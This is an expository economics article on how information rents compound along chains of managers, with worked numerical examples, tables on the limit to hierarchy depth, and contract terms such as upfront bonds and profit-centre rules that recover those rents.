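# Information rents in long hierarchies and the limit on how many tiers an organization can have

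## How private information earns a rent

An information rent is what a party earns, above its cost and its next best option, because it knows something the other side does not. If a roofer knows that a job will take four days, but the client thinks eight is just as likely, the roofer can usually charge for more than four. Such rents are a central subject of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which contracts and rules work when people have private information and act in their own interest.

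Information rents matter to the theory of organizations because whoever wants work done seldom deals directly with whoever does it. A navy orders a ship from a prime contractor, which orders the engines from a subcontractor, which orders castings from a foundry. Each firm may know something its customer does not, and can charge for it. The economists Preston McAfee and John McMillan argued in 1995 that an organization therefore costs more to run as the distance grows between the people who have information and the people who make decisions, so a long hierarchy may not survive competition.

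The principal, at the top of the chain, wants the task done and pays for it. The worker, at the bottom, does the task and privately knows what it costs. A manager is any party in between, who contracts with the tier below and does none of the task. Each contract between adjacent tiers is a link, and the depth n of a chain is the number of its links, so n = 1 when the principal contracts directly with the worker. The rent already appears at n = 1, where it is easiest to understand.

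### Hidden information and hidden effort

A principal may be unable to observe what a worker knows or what the worker does. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) uses "adverse selection" for the problem of getting people to share information honestly, and "moral hazard" for the problem of getting them to act as planned when their actions are hard to monitor. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, think "hidden knowledge" is probably a better name for adverse selection. In their examples, only the lawyer knows how hard a client's case is, and a defence ministry buys from the arms industry without knowing its exact costs.

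Both kinds of ignorance can produce a rent, but in different ways. Myerson's example of hidden effort is a project that needs 100 of capital and returns 240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The manager can work diligently, which gives a one-in-two chance of success, or abuse the position, which cuts the chance to one in four but brings a private benefit worth 30. Because diligence adds only a quarter to the probability of success, the manager must be at least 120 better off after success than after failure to have a reason to work diligently. A manager with no wealth to forfeit cannot be penalized, so the reward for success must be the full 120, which is 60 in expectation. The project's expected surplus is only 20, so no outsider will fund it. Each unit of wealth that the manager can put at stake lowers the rent by one unit.

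That rent arises because the worker has no money, but a worker who privately knows its cost before signing earns a rent however rich it is. Rasmusen (2005), in *Mechanism Design and Post-Contractual Hidden Knowledge*, describes an intermediate case, in which both sides know the same things when they sign and only one of them learns something new before acting. A manager who signs with the tier above before hearing from the tier below is in that position. Mookherjee notes in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (2006) that most of the theory of delegation concerns private information about costs. Effort plays a small part in what follows.

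### One principal, one worker, one price

Suppose a task is worth 1 to the principal. The worker knows what the task will cost to do, but the principal knows only that the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The worker's next best option is worth zero. Because the cost never exceeds 1, the task is always worth doing, and the average gain from doing it is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. A principal who could see the cost would pay the worker exactly that much and keep the whole gain.

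The principal cannot see the worker's cost, so it offers a take-it-or-leave-it price p. The worker accepts if its cost is below p, which happens with probability p, and the principal then keeps 1 − p. The principal's expected profit is therefore p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1/2. At that price, the principal expects a profit of 1/4, and half of the worthwhile tasks go undone.

A worker who accepts has a cost between 0 and 1/2, averaging 1/4, and so keeps 1/4 on average. The worker accepts half the time, so the expected rent is 1/8. The two parties together get 3/8 out of a possible 1/2. The missing 1/8 is the gain lost on tasks that would have cost more than 1/2. These are half of all tasks, and each would have brought a gain of 1/4 on average.

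| Price | Share of tasks the worker accepts | Principal expects | Worker expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 25% | 0.188 | 0.031 | 0.219 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 3/4 | 75% | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The table shows why the principal accepts the lost trades. Raising the price from 1/2 to 3/4 would recover half of them, but the principal would also pay an extra 1/4 to every worker who would have accepted 1/2. That extra pay would exceed the principal's gain from the recovered trades. At a price of 1, every task gets done, but the principal makes no profit.

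Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, analyzes the reverse case, in which a seller faces a single buyer whose valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller does best by refusing any price below 50, which gives it an expected revenue of 25. If it always sold, the buyer would claim to value the item at almost nothing.

The principal can see for free whether the worker did the task, so the rent does not depend on shoddy work. The standard model in Mookherjee (2009), *Incentives in Hierarchies*, also assumes that the principal monitors output at no cost. The worker still earns a rent because the principal does not know what the task costs the worker, and even perfect inspection of the product would not reveal it.

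The principal's greed is only partly to blame for the loss in this example. If the worker made the offer instead, it would ask for 1, the principal would be just willing to accept, and every task would get done. This works only because the worker knows what the task is worth to the principal. When each side has a private valuation and the two ranges overlap, no voluntary arrangement captures all the gains from trade. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) illustrates this with uniformly distributed valuations, for which the best arrangement has the parties trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the whole range.

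### Virtual cost

The same reasoning works for any pattern of costs. Let v be the value of the task to the principal, F(θ) the probability that the worker's cost is θ or less, and f(θ) the density at θ, which measures how many workers have a cost very near θ. Now let the principal raise its price from θ by a small amount ε. The higher price brings in about f(θ)ε additional workers, each paid about θ. It also hands an extra ε to the F(θ) workers who were willing already. Dividing the whole extra outlay by the number of additional workers gives the real cost of one more completed task:

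h(θ) = θ + F(θ)/f(θ)

This is the virtual cost, the true cost plus the extra rent the principal must pay to buy from that cost type. The principal should buy as long as value exceeds virtual cost. With costs uniform between 0 and 1, F(θ) = θ and f(θ) = 1, so h(θ) = 2θ. The principal therefore buys as long as 2θ is below the value of 1, which again gives a price of 1/2.

The formula can also be used to find when a rent causes no lost trades. If v is still 1 but the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, virtual cost is 2θ − 0.4, which reaches only 0.8 for the costliest worker. The principal offers 0.6, every worker accepts, and the average rent is 0.1. The average cost is still 1/2, but the principal is less uncertain about each worker's cost, so the rent is smaller and no trades are lost.

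When the principal can choose how much to buy, the waste comes from ordering too little. Laffont and Martimort consider a worker whose cost per unit is either low or high. If the principal offers each type the efficient quantity at a price that just covers its costs, the low-cost worker claims to be high-cost and keeps the difference in unit cost on every unit of the high-cost order. The low-cost worker's rent therefore depends on the size of that order. So the principal orders less than the efficient quantity from high-cost workers, only to reduce what it pays low-cost workers.

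Governments face this problem when they regulate monopolies. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) let prices and subsidies depend on the cost the firm reports, and the regulator has to trade off the firm's rent against efficient output. Their regulator, like the principal above, needs to know F, which is a strong assumption because someone who doesn't know what a task costs may not know how likely the various costs are either. Guo and Shmaya (2025) study the same problem without that assumption and look for a policy that works "fairly well" in all circumstances. The agent is tempted to overstate its cost whether or not the principal knows F, although the exact formula for virtual cost depends on knowing it.

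### The revelation principle

Instead of setting a single price, the principal could haggle, offer a menu of contracts, or decide by lottery whether to buy, and it is not obvious that all of these fail to improve on 1/4. The revelation principle makes it unnecessary to check them one at a time, because the principal could get the same outcome as any procedure by asking each party for its private information and committing to a rule that makes it in each party's interest to answer honestly.

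The proof starts with any procedure in which everyone plays as well as they can. Suppose each party instead confidentially reports what it knows to a trusted mediator, who works out what everyone would have said and done in the original procedure, including any bluffs, and puts the resulting outcome into effect. A party that lied would only make the mediator play badly on its behalf. If lying helped, as Myerson explains in his lecture, the party could have gained in the original procedure by "lying to himself", but it was already playing as well as it could.

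So it is enough to study contracts in which the worker reports its cost and has no reason to lie. Write x(θ) for the probability that a worker who reports θ gets the task, and U(θ) for the rent that an honest worker of cost θ expects. A worker of cost θ could report θ + ε instead. It would then earn what the honest θ + ε worker earns, plus ε more whenever it gets the task, because the task really costs it that much less. Honesty pays only if U(θ) is at least U(θ + ε) + ε·x(θ + ε). The costlier worker must likewise have no reason to understate its cost, and between them the two conditions pin the rent down. Starting from the highest possible cost, whose rent the principal can hold to zero, the rent grows at the rate x as cost falls:

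U(θ) = ∫ x(y) dy, with the integral running from θ up to the highest possible cost.

Averaging this over all workers gives the principal's expected profit as the average of x(θ) × (v − h(θ)). Payments no longer appear in the expression, so the principal only has to choose x. If virtual cost rises with θ, as it does for the uniform distribution and many other common ones, the best choice is x = 1 wherever v exceeds h(θ) and x = 0 everywhere else. A take-it-or-leave-it price achieves this, so in the running example 1/4 is the most the principal can get from any contract.

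The principle makes hierarchies hard to explain. A mediator could imitate a chain of managers, like any other procedure, and the principal could do the mediator's job by hearing from every party directly, deciding, and sending out instructions. Direct contracting with everyone therefore does at least as well as any chain, and Mookherjee's 2009 chapter concludes that in this setting "there is no role for a managerial hierarchy". In the running example, the principal still cannot expect more than 1/4 with one manager, or ten, between it and the worker if the managers have no special knowledge. A manager who knows something about the worker's cost can improve on that. But a principal who contracts with both of them, and asks the manager what it knows, does at least as well as one who lets the manager contract with the worker.

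Mookherjee's 2006 survey lists the assumptions that all this depends on. Communicating, processing information and writing complicated contracts must cost nothing. The parties must not collude, since workers who privately agree on their reports can defeat a rule that gives each of them an individual incentive to be honest. The principal must also be able to commit.

The principal gets its 1/4 only if everyone believes that it will stick to its first offer, even when it knows that a task it has to give up is worth doing. This commitment is demanding because the principal will want to raise its offer after a refusal. When a worker turns down 1/2, the principal learns that the cost lies between 1/2 and 1, and its best price for such a worker is 3/4. A worker with a cost of 0.4 who expects that second offer will refuse the first, giving up a sure gain of 0.1 to wait for a gain of 0.35.

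A theory of hierarchies must therefore explain both what a chain costs the principal compared with direct contracting and why anyone would use a chain. When communication is free, commitment is full and nobody colludes, a chain can at best match direct contracting, so only the cost question has an interesting answer.

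## How rents compound from tier to tier

A manager who starts out knowing no more than the principal about the worker's cost soon learns what the work costs to buy, because the manager deals with the worker and the principal does not. The manager can earn a rent on that knowledge, on top of the rent the worker already earns. Economists call this double marginalization, or a cascading of rents.

McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, modelled a firm whose owner knows less about its capabilities than the people who run it and work in it. The owner can take back some of their rents by paying them less than the full value of what they add, but this makes the firm inefficient. The degree of inefficiency depends on the elasticity of demand and the length of the managerial hierarchy, and the cost of running the hierarchy limits the size of the firm. The published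 version (McAfee and McMillan, 1995) explains that a long hierarchy may not survive competition because hierarchies need rents to function. These effects arise even though everyone in the firm behaves rationally.

As Mookherjee describes it in his 2006 survey, the set-up has one worker and a manager who knows no more about the worker's cost than the principal does. The manager also has limited liability, so nobody can force the manager to take a loss. This assumption matters most because, without it, a principal who foresaw the manager's rent would charge for it in advance. In his 2009 chapter, Mookherjee calls this the article's "central point".

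The calculations below illustrate the mechanism with the one-task example. They do not reproduce McAfee and McMillan's own model.

### One manager

Now suppose there is one manager between the principal and the worker. The task is still worth 1 to the principal, and its cost is still equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The principal promises the manager w for a finished task and nothing otherwise. The manager offers the worker a price p, which the worker accepts with probability p, so the manager's expected profit is p(w − p). The price that maximizes this profit is p = w/2, so the manager offers the worker half of what the principal promises.

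The principal's expected payoff is therefore (1 − w) × w/2, which is largest at w = 1/2. The principal would have offered the worker the same amount directly, but the manager offers the worker only 1/4. As a result, three quarters of the tasks go undone, up from half. The principal's expected payoff falls from 1/4 to 1/8, and the worker's rent falls from 1/8 to 1/32. The manager's expected payoff is 1/16.

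Since the contract is worth 1/16 to the manager, the principal would like to sell it for that amount. But the worker turns the manager down three times in four, and a manager who had paid 1/16 would then lose that money, which limited liability forbids.

The principal cannot insist on a smaller margin because it cannot see or control what the manager offers the worker. If the principal pays less, the manager cuts the worker's price too and still keeps half of what it gets. To have the worker offered 1/2 again, the principal would need to pay the manager 1, which is everything the task is worth. In this example, at least, a hierarchy needs rents to function in the sense that the manager passes on a decent price only if it keeps a lot for itself.

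### The recursion

The same argument works for longer chains and other patterns of cost. For a party k links above the worker, let hₖ(p) be the payment it must receive for a finished task before it will let a price of p reach the worker. The worker is zero links away and accepts any price that covers its cost, so h₀(p) = p.

A party k links up has to pay the tier below hₖ₋₁(p) for each finished task, and the worker accepts with probability F(p). The trade-off is the one behind virtual cost, except that each extra cent for the worker now costs the party hₖ₋₁′(p) cents, where the prime marks the rate at which the payment rises with p. The party keeps raising the worker's price until the outlay per additional task equals what it receives:

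hₖ(p) = hₖ₋₁(p) + hₖ₋₁′(p) × F(p)/f(p)

The principal receives the value v of the task itself, so in a chain of n links the worker's price solves v = hₙ(p), provided hₙ rises with p.

For k = 1, the formula is the virtual cost from the previous section. The compounding comes from the factor hₖ₋₁′(p), which equals 1 only on the link next to the worker. When costs are uniform between 0 and 1, a party with one manager below it has to raise its payment by two cents to get one more cent to the worker, because the manager keeps the other cent. A party with two managers below it has to raise its payment by four cents to get the worker one more.

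Another way to see the recursion is to treat the manager as a worker with a private cost. Mookherjee considers a manager who hears from the tier below before committing to a contract with the tier above. The job costs this manager the virtual cost h(θ), which the manager knows and the principal does not. The principal therefore faces the ordinary problem of buying from someone with a private cost, except that this cost already includes a rent. The principal's own virtual cost is calculated from h(θ), so it adds a second rent to the first.

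With uniform costs, each step doubles the payment, so hₙ(p) = 2ⁿp and the worker of a task worth 1 is offered 1/2ⁿ.

| Links | Price offered to worker | Principal expects | Everyone else's rents | Total surplus | Rents as share of surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 33% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/32 | 7/32 | 43% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 7/128 | 15/128 | 47% |

The principal pays 1/2 for a finished task in every row, but the average cost of the tasks that get finished falls as links are added. With direct contracting, the average finished task costs the worker 1/4, so the principal pays twice the true cost. With two links it pays four times the true cost, and with three links eight times.

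Total rents fall as the chain gets longer, from 0.125 with one link to 0.094 with two and 0.055 with three. Rents take a growing share of the surplus (approaching one half in very long chains), but the surplus shrinks faster than their share grows. With three links, only one task in eight is worth doing for everyone involved. Direct contracting loses a quarter of the possible gain of 1/2, and the three-link chain loses more than three quarters, nearly all of it on tasks that nobody does. Most of the loss from a long hierarchy therefore doesn't show up in its managers' total pay.

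The worker loses the most when the chain grows from one link to three, as its expected rent drops from 1/8 to 1/128. In the three-link chain, the manager nearer the principal expects 1/32 and the other expects 1/64. The managers are equally able and neither starts with any private knowledge, so the difference comes only from their positions.

A chain can also lose trades where direct contracting loses none. If the cost lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the principal can offer the worker 0.6 directly, get every task done and expect a payoff of 0.4. With one manager in between, the recursion gives h₂(p) = 4p − 1.2, so the worker is offered 0.55. A quarter of the tasks then go undone, and the principal's expected payoff falls to 0.225.

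### The limit on depth

Suppose the principal spends 0.05 per task to set up the chain, whether or not the task is done. In the uniform example, the principal's expected profit before this cost is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ with n links. That is 0.0625 with three links, which covers the cost, but about 0.031 with four, so a principal who needs four links does better to close down.

That limit applies even to a principal without rivals. A rival who manages with one link fewer earns twice as much before the set-up cost, and the ratio can be larger after it. For example, a principal with two links might earn 0.075 after the set-up cost, six times the 0.0125 earned with three.

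Competition tightens the limit further, because it lowers what a finished task is worth. Let v now be the price at which firms sell finished tasks to customers. A firm with n links expects v²/2ⁿ⁺¹ before its set-up cost. If two-link firms can enter the industry freely, they will do so until the price drops to about 0.63, where they break even. At that price, a three-link firm expects 0.025, half of what it needs to cover its set-up cost. If one-link firms can enter, the price drops to about 0.45, and two-link firms then expect only half of what they need.

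A chain's rents come out of the gap between the selling price and the true cost of the work, and competition closes that gap. This gives a concrete meaning to McAfee and McMillan's remark about competitive industries.

The comparison makes the strong assumption that the shorter firm can do the same job. *Cutting Out the Middleman*, a study of trading chains that uses original data on consumer goods imported into Nigeria, attributes such chains to economies of scale in trade costs. A trader who skips a link in such a market saves that link's margin but takes on the trade costs the link would have reduced.

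### Other patterns of cost and demand

The doubling at each link comes from the uniform distribution. More generally, if F(θ) = θ^α for costs between 0 and 1, a one percent rise in price increases the share of willing workers by α percent. F/f is then θ/α, so each link multiplies the payment by 1 + 1/α. When workers respond strongly to price (a high α), a manager gains less by offering them a lower price and so takes a smaller margin.

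Each added link divides the principal's profit by (1 + 1/α)^α. This factor increases with α because, although margins are thinner when α is higher, each one drives away more workers.

| α | Average cost | Each link multiplies the payment by | Each added link divides profit by | Most links viable with a set-up cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 3 | 1.73 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
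| 2 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.44 | 1 |

Part of the decline in the last column occurs because the work costs more on average when α is high, which would leave less profit even without rents. But the fourth column shows that the chain itself also becomes more expensive, so visible margins are a poor measure of what a tier costs.

As α grows, the fourth column approaches e, about 2.72. Bai, Feng and colleagues (2025) found the same number in a more general setting in *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer*. Their price of double marginalization is the principal's profit from dealing with the workers directly, divided by its profit from hiring through one intermediary. When F/f never falls as cost rises, the worst case for this ratio lies between e and 3.033, so the intermediary costs the principal at most about two thirds of its profit. Under a weaker condition the ratio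 can grow with the logarithm of the range of gains that workers might bring. With no condition on the distribution of costs it has no upper bound, so the principal could lose almost all of its profit.

Demand elasticity, the other influence that McAfee and McMillan name, matters when the principal chooses how much to order. Suppose customers buy ε percent less when the price rises by one percent. A seller facing such customers marks up its unit cost by a constant proportion, so doubling that cost doubles the price and divides sales by 2^ε. With uniform costs, each link doubles the principal's effective unit cost. Each added link therefore cuts the order to a worker of given cost to a quarter of its previous size if ε is 2, and to an eighth if ε is 3. A single firm in a competitive industry faces very elastic demand because its customers can buy the same thing elsewhere. This also suggests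 that long chains do badly under competition.

When output is divisible, however, the recursion holds only if the manager can learn the worker's cost and then deliver nothing without penalty. With one task and a single price, this condition always holds, because a manager whose worker refuses has nothing to deliver and owes nothing. But if the principal can require the manager to fill a minimum order however high the worker's cost turns out to be, limited liability requires only that the manager not lose money on that order. The principal then has to cover only what the manager actually pays the highest-cost worker, which is less than that worker's virtual cost, so the principal keeps some of the rent that the recursion would assign to the manager.

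### Competition within the chain

In the calculations so far, each party deals with exactly one party below it. This assumption is the most likely to fail in a market, and relaxing it changes the result substantially.

Suppose that two managers can both reach the same worker, and the principal promises 1/2 to whichever of them delivers the finished task. If one manager offers the worker 1/4, the other can offer slightly more and take the job. They outbid each other until they offer the worker the full 1/2, which leaves them no margin. The principal then expects 1/4, the same as with direct contracting, and the worker's rent returns to 1/8. In a three-link chain, competition of this kind at one tier removes one of the doublings, so the chain performs like one with two links. A chain's performance therefore depends on how many tiers can set a price without being outbid, which can be far fewer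 than the number of tiers on the organization chart.

It matters what the managers compete for. Suppose instead that they bid for the position by offering to accept less than 1/2, and that only the winner can then make the worker an offer. A manager who accepts 0.4 will offer the worker 0.2. The principal keeps 0.6 on a fifth of the tasks and expects 0.12, slightly less than the 0.125 it had before, so it would turn down the lower bid. Competition for the position could help the principal if managers paid for it in advance, but limited liability again prevents this. Inside a firm, a worker usually answers to one boss, so managers may compete heavily for promotion without competing for the worker.

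Competition among workers also helps. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a task brings the principal 4 if it succeeds, which it does half the time, and two available workers have independent costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the principal deals with the workers directly, she gives the job to the cheaper one and expects to earn 4/3. If she has to go through an intermediary, she does best by handing over about 42% of the reward, and expects to earn 0.77. The ratio of these two payoffs, called the price of double marginalization, is √3, or about 1.73.

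The same calculation gives a ratio of 2 with one worker, about 1.27 with ten, and about 1.05 with a hundred. The intermediary still offers a low price, but at least one of a hundred workers will almost certainly accept it. Bai and colleagues prove that the loss vanishes as the number of workers grows whenever F/f never falls as cost rises. One intermediary therefore causes the principal little loss when many workers can do the job.

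Real supply networks have both long and short routes, and both crowded and empty tiers. Jiang, Lin and Nguyen (2020), in *Market Equilibrium in Multi-tier Supply Chain Networks*, observe that earlier models mostly covered two extremes, networks with only two tiers and single-file chains of firms. In their model, a network's efficiency depends mainly on the length and number of its trading routes. The recursion describes a single-file chain, in which a buyer has one route to the goods.

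### Information, market power and who moves first

Compounding also depends on each tier not knowing the cost of the tier below. A manager who knows no more than the principal about the worker's cost reduces the principal's profit. But Mookherjee points out that if the manager knows that cost perfectly, the principal's problem is the same as if the manager were not there. The manager accepts any offer above the worker's cost and pays the worker exactly that cost. In the running example, the only difference from direct contracting is that the manager, rather than the worker, collects the rent of 1/8.

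A stack of markups also doesn't prove that anyone has private information. Bai and colleagues place their model in a tradition that goes back to Spengler's 1950 analysis of successive monopolies, such as a manufacturer and a retailer, and the arithmetic of markups can be identical in the two problems. Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary*, study a seller whose bidders can reach it only through one intermediary. Suppose there is a single buyer whose valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. By their formula for the intermediary's best response, if the seller asks 1/2, the intermediary adds 1/4. The buyer then buys at 3/4 with probability 1/4, so the seller's expected revenue is 1/8, compared with the 1/4 it could have expected by selling directly.

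Suppose a thousand customers replace that buyer, their valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and both firms know this. Demand is now certain, but if each firm has to charge the same price for every unit, the manufacturer will still ask 1/2 and the retailer will still add 1/4. *Price Setting on a Network* (2019) makes the same point about supply networks in general, where monopoly distortions accumulate even if all the firms are perfectly informed and fully rational. Markups that accumulate along a real chain are therefore evidence of market power, and attributing them to hidden costs requires further evidence.

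Who commits first also affects how the surplus is divided. In the calculations above, the principal names its payment and the manager responds. If the manager instead commits first to a fixed margin and the principal then chooses the worker's price, the manager's best margin is 1/2. The worker still gets an offer of 1/4, so total surplus is unchanged, but the manager now expects 1/8 and the principal 1/16. In the more general setting of Liu and colleagues, neither order of moves is always better. When seller and intermediary commit at the same time, both can do far worse than if either had gone first.

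These results all assume that the manager can offer the tier below any contract it likes. *Delegated Contracting* (2025) relaxes this assumption. Its principal cannot communicate with the agent at the bottom, but can restrict the contracts that the delegate in the middle may offer. The delegate also has private information, and its choice of contract may reveal some of it to the agent. The agent's contract must therefore make honesty worthwhile whatever the delegate knows, whereas a central designer would need to make honesty worthwhile only on average. The entire loss from delegation comes from the difference between these two requirements, and in some environments it is negligible. A chain of unrestricted monopolists, each setting a single price, is close to the worst case.

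### From a limit on length to a limit on size

McAfee and McMillan's 1995 article, "Organizational Diseconomies of Scale", may not explain why firms stop growing, despite its title. Mookherjee described the article in his 2006 survey, but a few pages later he wrote that rents cascading across tiers suggest costs will grow with the scale of a firm, "though explicit models of this phenomenon are still awaited". In a 2009 chapter, however, he called theirs a "model of organizational diseconomies of scale".

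The two statements are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the length of a hierarchy from the size of the firm. McAfee and McMillan give a reason why a longer hierarchy costs more and why competition might eliminate it. Mookherjee describes a case with only one worker. Adding managers there lengthens the hierarchy without increasing output, so the case cannot show that a firm that produces more needs a longer hierarchy.

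That step requires a limit on how many people one manager can deal with. A principal restricted to three links can still reach a thousand workers if each party can contract with ten others, and a million if each can contract with a hundred. A firm that large has other problems, such as coordinating its departments, and Mookherjee notes that research on delegation had paid little attention to these. Rents that compound along a chain limit its depth, sometimes to only a few tiers, but they limit the number of people in the organization only to the extent that something else limits how many others each party can contract with.

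## Contract terms that stop the compounding

A manager's margin compounds from tier to tier only because the principal has no way to take it back. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, worked out when the principal can recover all of it. They found that a chain can earn the principal as much as direct contracting if three conditions hold:

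- Contracting is top-down, so the manager accepts the principal's contract before it learns anything from the tier below.
- The principal observes either what the manager pays the tier below or how much of the work the manager does itself.
- The manager can bear a loss and is risk-neutral, which means that it cares only about its average payoff.

They also found that these conditions are generally necessary. Meeting them removes only the loss that the extra tiers add, so the worker still earns a rent and some trades are still lost, as under direct contracting.

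### A manager who pays in advance

The middle party in their model is a prime contractor, which does some of the work and buys the rest from a subcontractor. A manager who does none of the work is a simpler case, because the principal needs to observe only whether the task gets done.

In the running example, suppose the principal promises the manager the full value of a finished task, which is 1, and charges an upfront fee of 1/4. The manager faces the same problem the principal faced under direct contracting, so it also offers the worker 1/2. If the worker accepts, the manager collects 1, pays the worker 1/2, and gains 1/4 after the fee. If the worker refuses, the manager loses the 1/4 fee. Each outcome happens half the time, so the manager breaks even on average and is just willing to sign.

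The principal keeps its 1/4 whatever happens, the worker expects 1/8, and half of the tasks get done, as under direct contracting. The fee serves as a bond, which the manager forfeits if the task doesn't get done. It doesn't distort the manager's offer to the worker, because the manager has already paid it and no offer will change its size.

The same arrangement works at any depth. Suppose the manager who has paid 1/4 deals with another manager, promising it w for a finished task and charging it a fee. The second manager would offer the worker w/2 and expect to earn w²/4, so it will pay a fee of at most w²/4. The first manager collects that fee and keeps a margin of 1 − w with probability w/2, for an expected total of w/2 − w²/4. This is largest at w = 1, so the first manager does best to pass on the whole reward and recover its 1/4 through the fee. Every further manager would reason the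 same way, so the worker gets an offer of 1/2 and the principal expects 1/4 whether the chain has one link or ten.

Only the manager next to the worker bears any risk, but every other manager must have 1/4 available before they can recover that amount. If the manager next to the worker has no money, one layer of margin returns. In a three-link chain, the other manager then expects only 1/8 from the right to the task, so the principal can charge at most 1/8 for it. The chain then performs like a two-link chain without bonds.

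Limited liability rules out the full bond, but a manager with a little money can still post part of it. The table shows the principal's best contract with one manager for different values of the largest loss the manager can bear.

| Largest loss the manager can bear | Payment promised for a finished task | Price offered to worker | Principal expects | Manager expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
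| 0.0625 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0 |
| 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first 0.0625 of the bond only moves the manager's rent to the principal. The worker's offer stays at 1/4, and no additional tasks get done. Beyond that point the manager has no rent left to give up, and a larger bond lets the principal promise a larger reward, part of which reaches the worker. The principal gains little from the last part of the bond, because it already gets 96% of what it would get from direct contracting when the manager can lose 0.16.

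### Signing before learning

Suppose the manager has plenty of money but talks to the worker before deciding whether to pay the 1/4 fee. It will pay only if the worker has already agreed, so it never makes a loss, and the fee becomes a deduction from its reward. A finished task then brings the manager 3/4, and it offers the worker half of that, 3/8. The principal collects 1/4 only when the worker accepts, so its expected profit is about 0.094, less than the 0.125 it could get by promising 1/2 and charging no fee. Raising the fee to 1/2 brings the profit back to 0.125, and no other fee does better. The principal therefore gains nothing from the manager's wealth if the manager can wait for the worker's answer before paying.

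Mookherjee treats late signing and limited liability as closely related because, under either one, the manager never ends up worse off for having taken the contract. The principal therefore can't charge in advance for what the manager will learn. The same is true if the manager signs first but can later walk away at no cost.

Early signing may be hard to enforce. Mookherjee concedes that a prime contractor would want to talk to its subcontractor before answering the principal, who may be unable to stop it. Builders do this when they collect quotes before bidding for a job. A standing contract for many future tasks comes closer to meeting the condition, since nobody yet knows what each task will cost, and it also makes the risk easier to bear. If a manager signs for a hundred tasks with independent costs, it owes 25 in fees, but its overall gain or loss will usually be less than 5.

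### The profit-centre rule

The principal has to observe more when the middle party can also do the work. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1997), in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, use an example in which either the prime contractor or the subcontractor can do the whole of a task that must be done. Suppose each has a private cost drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A principal who contracts directly with both gives the job to the cheaper one. It can do this with an auction that pays the winner the loser's asking price, which is 2/3 on average.

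Suppose instead that the principal deals only with the prime contractor and sees only that the task got done. A prime contractor whose own cost is 0.6 will offer the subcontractor 0.3, because a lower price saves money whenever the subcontractor accepts. If the subcontractor's cost is between 0.3 and 0.6, the prime contractor does a job that the subcontractor could have done for less. The principal must also pay a flat price that even the costliest prime contractor would accept. By Melumad and colleagues' formula, that price is 3/4, an eighth more than under direct contracting.

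If the principal can see who did the work, it can tax the prime contractor for doing the task itself. The right tax is h(θ) − θ, the prime contractor's virtual cost minus its true cost, which is 0.6 here. Doing the job itself now costs the prime contractor 1.2 in all, so it offers the subcontractor half of that, 0.6. This offer equals the prime contractor's true cost, so the cheaper party does the work. To set the tax, the principal must ask the prime contractor for its cost and add a fixed payment that makes an honest answer worthwhile.

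If the principal sees the subcontractor's bill but not who did what, it can use the rule that Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1992), in *A theory of responsibility centers*, developed for divisions of a firm. The division is a profit centre, and once the subcontractor's bill is settled, its head receives

pay = γ(θ) × (B − t) + β(θ), where γ(θ) = θ/h(θ).

Here B is the revenue, t is the subcontractor's bill, and β(θ) is a salary that depends on the cost the head reports. The head still has to use this pay to cover the cost of any work it does itself.

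The fraction γ is below one because of the head's own information rent. A unit of the head's work costs the head θ but costs the principal h(θ), which includes the rent. A head who kept the whole profit would count its own work at θ and so outsource less than the principal wants. If the head keeps only the share γ of any profit but still bears all of its own costs, it chooses how much to outsource as if each unit of its own work cost θ/γ, which equals h(θ).

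With costs uniform between 0 and 1, γ is 1/2 for every prime contractor. Counting revenue as 1, the salary in this example is zero, so the pay is half of 1 − t. A prime contractor with a cost of 0.6 receives 0.5 if it does the job itself, and so loses 0.1. If the subcontractor accepts an offer of p, the prime contractor receives (1 − p)/2 and has no cost. Its best offer is 0.6, and in general each prime contractor offers its own cost. The principal's average outlay is again 2/3.

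Even when the bill is visible, the prime contractor must still be able to bear losses. With a cost of 0.6, it gains 0.2 if the subcontractor accepts and loses 0.1 if the subcontractor refuses. Its expected gain is 0.08, but only if it can absorb the 0.1 loss.

Mookherjee warns against reading the rule as a sale of the firm, because the principal keeps a share of the profit. But a manager who does none of the work has no cost of their own to undercount, so their fraction is one and the rule becomes the outright sale described earlier.

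The principal doesn't have to read the subcontracts or know what the parties told each other. If there are several subcontractors, it needs only the sum of their bills. It doesn't need the bills at all when the two parties' contributions must come in fixed proportions, because the prime contractor then can't substitute its own work for the subcontractor's. But a prime contractor free to choose the total quantity will still produce too much, because its rent is a benefit to itself but a cost to the principal. Mookherjee suggests this is one reason managers build empires. In the model of Baron and Besanko (1992), the principal avoids the problem by setting the quantity itself.

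The rule depends on a truthful bill, and two parties who collude can inflate the bill and share the proceeds. It also depends on costs that vary continuously. According to Mookherjee, Severinov (2008) found that when costs can take only a few values, delegation matches direct contracting only under further conditions on how strongly the two contributions complement each other.

### Many tiers and branches

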